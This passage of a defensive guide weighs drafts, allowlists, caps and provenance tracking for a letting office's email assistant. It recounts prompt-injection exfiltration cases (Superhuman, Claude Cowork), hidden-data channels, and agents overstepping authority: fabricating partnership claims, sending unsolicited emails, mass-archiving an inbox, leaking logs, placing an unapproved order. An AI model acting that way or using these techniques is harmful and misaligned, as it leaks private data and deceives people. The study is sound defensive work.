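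Email aliases can make an allowlist too permissive or too strict. Many mail services deliver anna+rent@ to the same mailbox as anna@, but others treat them as two different people. A gateway that removes everything after the plus sign may therefore allow an address that nobody approved. If it keeps the full address, it will sometimes refuse a legitimate alias, but the manager will notice and can add it.

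An address field can also contain a display name, and that name can look like an address. The gateway and the mail service might then parse the field differently, so the gateway approves one address and the service delivers to another. The gateway can avoid this by discarding the original field and building a new one from the bare addresses it has checked.

A distribution list puts several recipients behind one address. The gateway can expand the office's own lists if it has permission to read their membership, and it should do so at each send because members change. It can't expand a contractor's lists or detect that a tenant's mailbox automatically forwards everything to her brother. An allowlist controls only which mailbox receives a message first, so whoever adds an entry is also trusting anyone that mailbox forwards to.

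### Other ways out

An agent that can't email a stranger may be able to reach one with another tool, even if no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that as models improve, they get better at reaching a goal by routes nobody anticipated when writing the rules. Every tool that can send data out therefore needs its own destination check.

| Tool | Destination to check | Easy to miss |
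|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Every invited participant | People added to an existing event |
| File sharing | Every person or group given access | Links that work for anyone, and folders that outsiders can already open |
| Web request | The site, and the account or form on it | Data written into the web address itself |
| Remote image | The site that hosts the image | The request goes out when a program displays the text |
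| Payment | The account number | A familiar payee name on a different account |
| Code | The remote repository and any invited collaborators | A command that names only a local folder |

The code row shows a problem that email doesn't have. Summers and colleagues describe a tool for publishing code whose only argument is a folder on the agent's own machine. The call contains no destination to check against the allowlist, because an earlier step determined where the folder's contents go. Their rules therefore guard that earlier step.

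Web access is the hardest to restrict with a list. An agent that researches boiler prices has to follow links it hasn't seen before, and refusing them all would make it useless. Summers and colleagues therefore limit browsing to a specified site only if the user's task names one, whereas they refuse email and payments by default. Allowing open browsing is a reasonable compromise for usefulness, but it can leak private data, since a request for a web page can carry that data in its address. An agent that holds private data and doesn't need the open web shouldn't have access to it. Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent, for example, denies network access by default.

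An agent that holds a mail credential can use a general-purpose web-request tool to bypass the email allowlist, just as it can with its own scripts. Microsoft warns that agents with such a tool often bypass the controls built into ready-made connections to other services.

### When outsiders can use an allowed domain

A list of permitted sites protects data only if an attacker can't collect it at any of those sites. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, summarises a case where such a list failed. A user asked the mail assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent messages, and a hidden instruction in one of them caused it to submit content from dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. The assistant could load images only from approved sites, but these included docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there, and the form can store data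 sent in the address of an image request. Superhuman has since fixed the problem.

Anthropic reports a similar failure in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The allowlist included the domain of Anthropic's own service because the agent needed to reach it. A malicious file contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it permits everything the domain can do, for any account.

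To fix this, a proxy now checks the credential as well as the domain. It passes only requests that carry the session's own credential, so the agent can use the service only as its user. The same approach works for file storage, where the gateway can allow the office's account and refuse every other account on the same site. If the gateway can't tell accounts apart, it should treat the site as open to strangers.

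### Volume caps

A volume cap, which limits how many messages the agent can send in a given time, is useful even if every recipient is on the allowlist. Bloomberg's *OpenClaw User Says AI Went Rogue, Highlighting Risks of Agents* describes an engineer, Chris Boyd, who gave OpenClaw access to iMessage. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. An allowlist might have protected the contacts, but Boyd and his wife would have been on it. AgentMail mentions that two automated mailboxes can also cause such a flood if they keep answering each other.

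Nylas suggests a cap of 50 messages an hour per mailbox, in addition to its daily limit of 200. Its platform can enforce the daily limit, but the hourly one has to run in the builder's own code. The office should base its caps on its own normal volume. If the assistant usually sends 15 messages a day, a daily limit of 30 would stop a loop much sooner than a limit of 200.

A cap's effect also depends on what it counts. Nylas' sample code counts calls, so a single message to 300 people counts as one. Sluice can limit the number of recipients in one email, and Google's *Recipient policies and controls* lists an administrator setting for the same purpose. A separate limit on messages to each recipient would help in a case like Boyd's, because under an hourly cap of 50 his wife could still have received 50 messages in an hour.

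The sample also keeps its count in the program's memory, so the count returns to zero if the program crashes and restarts, as it might during a malfunction. A builder should store the count where a restart won't erase it.

Retries can also cause duplicates. When a connection fails, the software tries again, even though the first message may have gone out. Nylas lets each request carry a unique key, and a second request with the same key returns the first result instead of sending again. But the sample code creates a new key every time it runs, so a retry that reruns the whole function would count as a new message, and the tenant could get two. To prevent this, the software has to create one key for each message and reuse it on every retry.

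When the agent reaches a cap, the gateway should hold the remaining messages and alert a person, because one of them may be an urgent reply about a gas leak. A cap does not prevent a theft that takes only a few messages, and a single email can contain every tenant's bank details.

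## Which harms do drafts and allowlists stop, and which remain?

Forced drafting stops a bad message only if the reviewer notices the problem, and an allowlist stops one only if the recipient isn't on the list. The table compares the two restrictions on six kinds of failure. The last column shows both used together, with the gateway refusing messages to unlisted recipients and saving all others as drafts.

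| Failure | Drafts only | Allowlist only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | A reviewer who checks the address can catch it | Blocks unlisted addresses, but not a mix-up between two listed people | Mix-ups between listed people depend on the reviewer |
| False content | A reviewer who knows the facts can catch it | No protection for listed recipients | Depends on the reviewer |
| Exfiltration to an outsider | A reviewer who notices the data or the address can catch it | Blocks it, unless the agent has another way out | Blocks most attempts, and the reviewer may catch the rest |
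| Harmful content to an allowed recipient | A reviewer who recognises the harm can catch it | No protection | Depends on the reviewer |
| Mass sending | Messages pile up unsent | Protects strangers, but not listed people | Messages to listed people pile up unsent |
| Deletion | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Catching false content requires a reviewer who knows the facts. The property manager would probably notice an offer of a parking space that doesn't exist, but a temporary worker reviewing drafts on the manager's day off might not.

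An attacker can cause harm without choosing the recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that plans its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it chooses the boss's address before reading the calendar. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can corrupt the body of the email. At the letting office, a hidden instruction could make the assistant send tenants new bank details for their rent. The allowlist wouldn't block these emails because every tenant is on it, and tenants have good reason to trust a message from the office's address.

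With forced drafting, a flood of messages stays in the Drafts folder and does no harm unless someone sends them in bulk. An allowlist without forced drafting also needs a volume cap to protect the people on the list.

Neither drafts nor allowlists stop an agent from deleting or archiving email, because both restrict only sending. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes an agent that was supposed to empty its inbox and did so by archiving every email at once. To prevent this, the gateway has to check archiving and deletion calls.

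If the office instead sent messages to listed recipients immediately and held only the rest as drafts, each message would have to pass only one of the two checks. The fraudulent bank details would reach the tenants, who are on the list, without anyone at the office seeing them.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The attack needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the agent and the external communication gets the private data out.

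An allowlist limits the third element, external communication, to approved recipients. A draft leaves the sending to a person. Both work only for the channels they cover, and Willison considers the possible channels almost limitless. He reports that vendors usually fixed such exploits by closing the channel the data had left through.

He advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three elements at once. But many useful agents, including the letting office's assistant, need all three.

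Filters that try to detect malicious text are not reliable enough to let the office keep all three. Willison says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

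Willison himself raises a second objection, that the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete the mailbox or send tenants false bank details doesn't need to steal any data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

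- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a booking. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says it shouldn't operate autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

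Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which resembles the letting office's. Email-Bot would satisfy the rule if it could read mail only from trusted senders or had no access to sensitive data. It would also satisfy the rule if it could send new emails only to trusted recipients (an allowlist) or only after a person had checked the draft (forced drafting).

With an allowlist, however, Email-Bot can still communicate externally, so it technically keeps all three properties. An attacker may be able to collect data at an approved destination, as in the Superhuman case.

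Because the rule applies to each session, the office could also divide the work between two assistants. One could answer enquiries without access to tenants' records, so an instruction hidden in an enquiry couldn't make it reveal their bank details. The other could handle deposits, with its replies saved as drafts.

Willison liked the rule but soon added an objection to his post, which he also shared in a discussion thread (simonw, 2025). He pointed out that combining untrustworthy inputs with changing state can cause harm even without private data, although Meta's diagram marked that combination as safe. For example, a hidden instruction could make the enquiries assistant offer every flat at half the rent. Meta has since changed the diagram.

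Meta says that following the rule is also not enough to protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or spam. It adds that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule doesn't suit some uses, such as background processes, because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

### How often attacks on email agents succeed

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker who knows only the victim's email address can do. Existing injection templates succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. Attacks designed for email agents succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%).

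The researchers also tested 63 real email applications with different models and mail services. They hijacked all 63, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. They informed 67 vendors, and 22 formally acknowledged the risk. The work has led to 16 CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for known security flaws.

These results don't show how often attacks happen. A hijacked agent can also do only what its permissions allow, so one behind a strict gateway may cause little harm. But the results are a good reason to design the restrictions on the assumption that someone will eventually hijack the agent.

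Wu and colleagues list deceptive output as one of the main risks, alongside stealing private data and sending phishing emails. A hijacked assistant could tell the manager that a fraudulent invoice is genuine. Neither a draft nor an allowlist prevents this, because the false statement goes to the user instead of an outside recipient. Deceptive output could also make her review less reliable if she relies on the assistant's summary when she checks its drafts.

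### How often agents overstep

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of agents doing more than their users had authorised, and uses them to build 286 test tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. In the run the paper describes, the agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

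Each of four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% for the best combination of model and settings to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. This claim is too strong for ordinary use, because they based the tasks on cases in which agents had already gone wrong and deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the unauthorised actions. But they counted only the violations they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

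They also compared 87 pairs of tasks, with a malicious injection in one version and a pressure that might arise in everyday work in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the everyday pressure, so a defence that only detects attacks would miss many failures. This doesn't show that attackers are the smaller problem, since Wu and colleagues' results varied enormously with the type of attack.

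Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, but they didn't randomly assign agents to ask, so asking may not be the cause. A real user might also help less than the simulated one, which was set up to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed. An agent that chooses when to ask can also ask about one action and take another without asking. A gateway removes that choice for the actions it covers.

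### A PR agent's mistakes

Semafor reported that an AI agent gave a reporter its logs, which contained other journalists' names. The agent was one of seven that were organising a networking event under the supervision of three people. An allowlist of thread participants would have allowed the leak, because the agent was replying to the reporter. Forced drafting would have let a person stop the leak if they had read the logs closely enough to notice the names.

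The agent also revealed that another agent had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and had then lost its email access. An allowlist might not have prevented the order, since a team planning an event would probably have its caterer on the list. If the second agent ordered by email, as its loss of email access suggests, forced drafting would have held the message as a draft. Requiring approval for any spending above a small amount would have been more reliable, because it would also cover orders placed on a website.

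### Unsolicited emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Gmail account (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). The agents have caused two email incidents, and the restrictions would have affected each incident differently.

In the first case, agents promoted a game and a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications, including, by Tekofsky's account, false claims about partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. AI Village's version of *What Do We Tell the Humans?* adds that only one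 charity answered the emails about the benefits tool, and that it rejected two agents separately.

An allowlist of the charities' and journalists' real addresses would have done little good here. It would have blocked the emails to invented addresses, which nobody received, but the false claims would still have reached real people. Forced drafting would have let someone check whether the partnerships existed.

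The second incident began on 22 December 2025, when the project told the agents to do random acts of kindness. *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that they sent hundreds of unsolicited appreciation emails to developers and educators, and changed their approach after complaints. One email, sent on Christmas Day, thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who responded furiously in public. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reports, based on the project's records, that Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the data attached to a code change and emailed him on its own initiative.

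An allowlist of people who had agreed to receive such emails would have prevented this. Forced drafting might not have, because the email to Pike was polite and a reviewer looking for errors might have approved it. In a reply that Willison quotes, Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the reaction had been more negative than the team would have predicted, so a reviewer from the team could easily have misjudged it too.

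The project first responded by telling the agents in their prompt not to send unsolicited emails. The agents now have a tool for requesting approval, in which they specify a message's recipient and content. Binksmith says the team approves a request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. The agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first.

As Binksmith describes it, however, the tool relies on the prompt, which instructs agents to use it and not to send a message after a refusal. An agent that ignored these instructions could still send the message. Willison first thought the project should disable the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with open access to a computer could register for free webmail elsewhere. An effective restriction would have to limit what the computers can reach on the internet, which would make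 it harder for the project to study how agents perform in the real world.

### A calculation of remaining harm

To compare the restrictions, the letting office could estimate the harm that remains under each of them:

```
remaining harm = sum over failure types of
    number proposed
    × share not blocked by the rule
    × share the reviewer misses
    × loss per failure
```

If there is no rule, or no reviewer, the corresponding share is 100%. All the numbers below are invented and cover one year.

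| Failure | Number proposed | Not blocked by allowlist | Reviewer misses | Loss each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | 20 | 80% | 30% | £200 |
| False content | 50 | 80% | 40% | £60 |
| Exfiltration to an outsider | 2 | 5% | 10% | £20,000 |
| Harmful content to an allowed recipient | 2 | 100% | 50% | £2,000 |
| Mass sending | 1 | 50% | 10% | £1,000 |
| Deletion | 1 | 100% | 100% | £1,000 |

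With both restrictions, for example, messages to the wrong recipient cause 20 × 0.8 × 0.3 × £200 = £960 of harm. The allowlist blocks some messages with false content because they are addressed to new enquirers, who aren't on the list.

The restrictions also cost money. Suppose the assistant proposes 3,000 legitimate messages a year, 500 of them to new enquirers. If the gateway refuses those 500, the office loses an average of £10 per message in missed lettings. Reviewing each legitimate draft costs 50p of the manager's time.

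| Arrangement | Remaining harm | Legitimate messages blocked | Review time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | £53,000 | £0 | £0 | £53,000 |
| Drafts only | £9,500 | £0 | £1,500 | £11,000 |
| Allowlist only | £13,100 | £5,000 | £0 | £18,100 |
| Both | £5,170 | £5,000 | £1,250 | £11,420 |
| Send to listed recipients, draft the rest | £17,430 | £0 | £250 | £17,680 |

With these numbers, drafts alone are slightly cheaper than both restrictions together. Adding the allowlist prevents £4,330 of harm and saves £250 of review time, but it costs £5,000 in lost enquiries.

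That ranking depends on how carefully the manager reads. It assumes she misses 10% of the exfiltration drafts. If she misses more than about 11%, using both restrictions costs less than using drafts alone. At 20%, drafts alone cost £15,000 and both together cost £11,620. If attackers double their exfiltration attempts, the cost rises by £4,000 with drafts alone, but by only £200 if there is also an allowlist.

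The loosest arrangement does poorly in the table, but the manager reads only 500 legitimate drafts instead of 3,000 and might read them more carefully. If reading all 3,000 made her miss 30% of the exfiltration drafts, using drafts alone would cost £19,000. The loosest arrangement would then be cheaper, provided she still missed only 10% under it.

The formula also assumes that the manager is equally likely to notice an exfiltration attempt whether or not the recipient is on the list. She is probably more likely to miss one addressed to the plumber's hacked mailbox than one addressed to a stranger. But even if she missed every attempt that the allowlist let through, the cost of exfiltration with both restrictions would rise only from £200 to £2,000.

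With both restrictions in place, the largest remaining loss is £2,000, from harmful content sent to allowed recipients, such as the false bank details sent to tenants. A rule that checked whether the bank details came from the office's own records could reduce that loss without blocking legitimate messages to the same people, which a stricter allowlist can't do.

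## Can rules take into account where the data and the request came from?

An allowlist doesn't stop an agent from sending private data to someone on it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent is reconciling supplier invoices for a user, who has told it to send only the totals to the external auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a gateway that checks only this call would allow it.

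A person or a rule can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the data behind a file. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself. Cumulative violations don't require an attacker, since an agent could also put the wrong rows in a file by mistake.

To catch it, a rule needs the attachment's provenance, which is a record of where data or an instruction came from. A builder can either design the agent so that text from untrusted sources can't determine its actions, or track where each piece of data came from and check that record before the agent sends anything.

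### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns of the first kind. None of them depends on recognising malicious text.

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions. A customer service chatbot, for example, might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the page for changing her password. The model never sees the results of these actions, so text in them can't influence it, but the agent can do only what its builder anticipated.

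A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results, so injected text in those results can't add a call. The text can still change the content of a planned call, such as when a malicious calendar entry corrupts an email to the user's boss.

The map-reduce pattern is for collections of documents. If the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. The agent then collects the matching files and sends the email. A malicious file can be wrongly labelled an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

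The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, ordinary software stores it in a variable. The privileged model can use the variable in a tool call without receiving its contents, so instructions hidden in the email don't reach the model that has tools.

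Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a short program that calls the tools and the quarantined model. Software then runs the program on the untrusted data. As with a fixed plan, injected text can't add steps, but it can alter the content that passes through them.

Context minimisation addresses malicious text in the user's own request. A customer might ask a chatbot for a quote on a car and include text designed to get a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the software removes the customer's text before the model writes the answer.

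### What an attacker can still do to an email assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these ideas to an email and calendar assistant. It can summarise a project's status, tell the user's regular collaborators that she will be on holiday, or answer an email with information from her other messages. An attacker can send her emails and calendar invitations containing any text, images or attachments. He may want to steal information, hide a message from her, or have the assistant write in her name to ask a colleague to approve something security-sensitive.

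One design has the user confirm every consequential action. This is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface. Exempting messages within the organisation would let the fraudulent request to the colleague go out unconfirmed. Even a vigilant user might miss data that the assistant has encoded in non-printing characters, which don't show on the screen. Converting a draft to plain text wouldn't necessarily remove them, so a gateway should strip them separately.

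Another design fixes the plan before the assistant reads any mail. This makes an email assistant only slightly less useful, because a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions it takes. But the plan has to be flexible enough to cover, for example, an unknown number of messages to collaborators the assistant hasn't identified yet. The paper acknowledges that untrusted data can still influence the recipients and the text. If the user replies to an attacker's email, instructions hidden in that email could make the assistant look up more sensitive information and encode it in the reply.

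In the dual LLM pattern, only the quarantined model reads the attacker's email. But that model also has any private data it needs to draft the reply, and the privileged model sends the draft without seeing it. The draft could contain encoded data, instructions to a colleague, or a new prompt injection.

These patterns therefore protect the choice of actions better than the content of those actions. When the user has asked the assistant to reply to the attacker, any leaked data goes to the intended recipient through a planned call. Stopping the leak requires checking where the text of the reply came from.

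### How labels follow the data

Provenance tracking applies information-flow control, an established area of computer security. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* cites work on information-flow control from 1976. Provenance tracking has three steps.

1. **Label the inputs.** Whenever a tool returns data, software records who may read it and whether its source is trusted. Flat 4's deposit statement is trusted, because it comes from the office's records, and only the property manager and that tenant may read it. An enquirer's email is untrusted.
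2. **Carry the labels along.** Anything made from several inputs is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.
3. **Check the labels at the send.** The gateway compares the recipients with the people who may read the message. It also checks whether untrusted text influenced the decision to send or the choice of recipient.

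As a rule, this might look as follows:

```
readers(result) = people who may read every input
trusted(result) = yes, if every input is trusted

before a send:
    if the decision to send or a recipient is untrusted:
        hold or refuse
    if any recipient is not in readers(message):
        hold or refuse
    otherwise:
        allow
```

This rule would stop the assistant from sending flat 4's deposit statement to flat 14, which a recipient allowlist would permit.

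The rule is too strict for the letting office's enquiries, since a new enquirer's address always comes from an untrusted email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a policy that requires an allowlisted recipient only if the body of the message is secret. With that policy, the assistant could tell any enquirer, even a thief posing as one, whether a flat is available, but it could send a reply containing tenants' bank details only to someone on the list.

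In the auditor example, the totals are made from the raw invoice rows and inherit their restrictions, so the agent couldn't send the auditor anything. Someone has to write an exception, known as declassification, which could, for example, allow the output of a particular summing tool to go to the auditor.

Language models also make the second step hard. If a model reads 20 documents and then writes an email, it is hard to tell which ones influenced the text, so a cautious system gives the email the labels of all 20. Once the model has read one untrusted message, everything it proposes is treated as untrusted, and the agent can do very little.

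### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which avoids this problem by combining labels with two models. Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL closes a gap in his own dual LLM pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In his example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but if the notes contain hidden instructions, it may return an attacker's address instead, and the privileged model would send the document there.

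CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Since the address came from the notes, it counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the tool's policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy for sending email might allow only known addresses and let the user decide about any others.

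The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, says the approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a 67% completion rate, but this figure is second-hand and may describe an early version. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky.

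CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a policy can't naturally express a requirement about the whole task, such as that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket. If a plan lacks a required approval, CaMeL may detect this only after the agent has done most of the work. The paper's extension checks all possible paths through the plan before any tool runs, and prompts the model to repair a plan that fails.

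### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES puts that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it.

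Sometimes the agent's next action depends on the contents of an email. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of her last three emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model can give the planner a single yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

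Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. They did not force answers into fixed forms such as yes or no, because few of the tasks needed it. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded without checks and none with them. The researchers made these counts themselves after reviewing the benchmark's scoring by hand. They excluded attacks that changed a text without redirecting the agent or breaking the confidentiality policy, so false content could still get through.

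The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but the agent then completed far fewer tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
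| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four types, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without checks. The travel result was poor partly because GPT-4o often mishandled variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Better models may therefore recover some of the loss.

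The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A letting office wouldn't know in advance where an attacker will hide text, so it would have to distrust more fields or risk trusting one that an attacker uses.

FIDES also tracks only the direct movement of data, not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant sends "please call the office" only to tenants in arrears, the text contains nothing private, but anyone who sees the recipients can work out who owes rent. Tallam and Miller describe a similar leak in CaMeL, where a program reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times, so anyone with access to the site's log can work out the number by counting the requests. Blocking all such leaks would mean blocking most useful actions, so Costa and colleagues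 accept them.

### ActGov

Researchers have more recently tried to keep agents useful on tasks where the next steps depend on what the agent finds. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent propose any action, then uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow it based on facts about its context, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The rules limit each task to the tools it needs, prohibit some actions in every task, and set conditions such as prior approval for uncertain cases.

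A language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of harmless tasks and records of successful attacks. A program called a solver then searches systematically for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated security requirement. Administrators review the result before it goes into use.

The solver's guarantee holds only if its facts are correct. ActGov uses a language model to determine some of these facts, including where an argument came from. The model can choose only from fixed answers, which limits an attacker's options, but if it labels a stranger's address as supplied by the user, the rules can allow the wrong call. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this weakness by recording each argument's origin as it runs the program.

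On held-out AgentDojo tests with four models, no attacks succeeded against ActGov, while 3.1% to 6.9% succeeded without a defence. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% succeeded against ActGov, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. The tests used the benchmarks' standard attacks, and an attacker who adapted to ActGov might do better.

The reduction in completed tasks varied by model and benchmark. With DeepSeek-v4-pro and no attack, completion fell from 87.8% to 75.5% on AgentDojo and from 76.7% to 60.0% on AgentDyn. With Qwen3.6-flash, it stayed at 66.7% on AgentDyn but fell from 85.7% to 71.4% on AgentDojo.

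Zhang and colleagues also ran CaMeL, which completed between 18.4% and 30.6% of AgentDojo's tasks and none of AgentDyn's. The AgentDojo results are far below the 67% that Tallam and Miller cite. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL to their setup and were comparing it with their own system, ActGov, so their figures may understate its performance. But the zero on AgentDyn is plausible for a system that plans first, because many of that benchmark's tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions it finds along the way.

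ActGov's rules didn't transfer well to unfamiliar work. Rules developed on AgentDojo still stopped every attack in AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules developed for AgentDyn. An office that gave its assistant a new set of tools could find it refusing nearly everything until someone updated the rules.

### A monitor for cumulative violations

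Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for cases like the auditor's. It records the agent's calls directly rather than relying on the agent's description of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links the file to everything that went into it. The user's policy can specify permitted transformations as well as recipients, so it can distinguish totals from raw rows. The monitor then classifies each consequential action as allowed, a violation, or unknown because part of the record is missing. In the tests, the gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

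| Agent | Gate | Unsafe effects in malicious runs | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented most of the unsafe effects, and each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks with it in place. In a separate test, the full monitor detected 86.2% of cumulative violations, but only 60.0% without the links between files and 20.0% without its running record of earlier events.

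Incomplete records did more harm. When the monitor could see only part of what the agent did, the agent completed 76.7% of harmless tasks, down from 83.3% with full records. This could be a common problem, since some tools run on other companies' servers and provide little information about what they did. Attacks designed with the monitor in mind raised the number of unsafe effects from 6 to 12 for the Llama agent.

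Both agents used small open models, which are much weaker than the models in current products. The runs covered just 24 attack scenarios, each repeated with different random seeds, and the detection test used scripted variants of those scenarios. The results show that tracking a file's history can work, but not how often it would work in a real office. The researchers also tried the monitor's records as an aid for human reviewers.

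### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide who may read each piece of data and what each tool may do with it. In a passage Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write and maintain these policies. Willison says this makes him "deeply nervous" because he still struggles with such policies after two decades in application security. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies, and they recommend shared rules that several tools can reuse.

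Research and products differ on who writes the restrictions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that end users write restrictions in ordinary language in four policy layers of commercial products, but in none of the 13 papers it examined. Ordinary language is easier to write, but some of these layers, such as the CLAUDE.md file in Claude Code, are text for the model to read, so they can fail in the same way as Yue's instruction.

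Software can generate some labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* suggests inferring who may receive a record from contacts or existing access permissions. The letting office's database already links each deposit statement to a tenant, so those statements would be easy to label. A long email thread that mentions three tenants and a builder's quote would be much harder. Costa and colleagues assume that an email's sender and recipients may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely.

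*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends rule templates that a manager can fill in without programming, because most policies organisations need are simple conditions, such as whether a certain type of step has occurred. It also advises running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have flagged. Rules that seem reasonable individually can together interrupt most useful work, and a trial on typical tasks would reveal this before it affected anyone.

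### Tasks that become impossible

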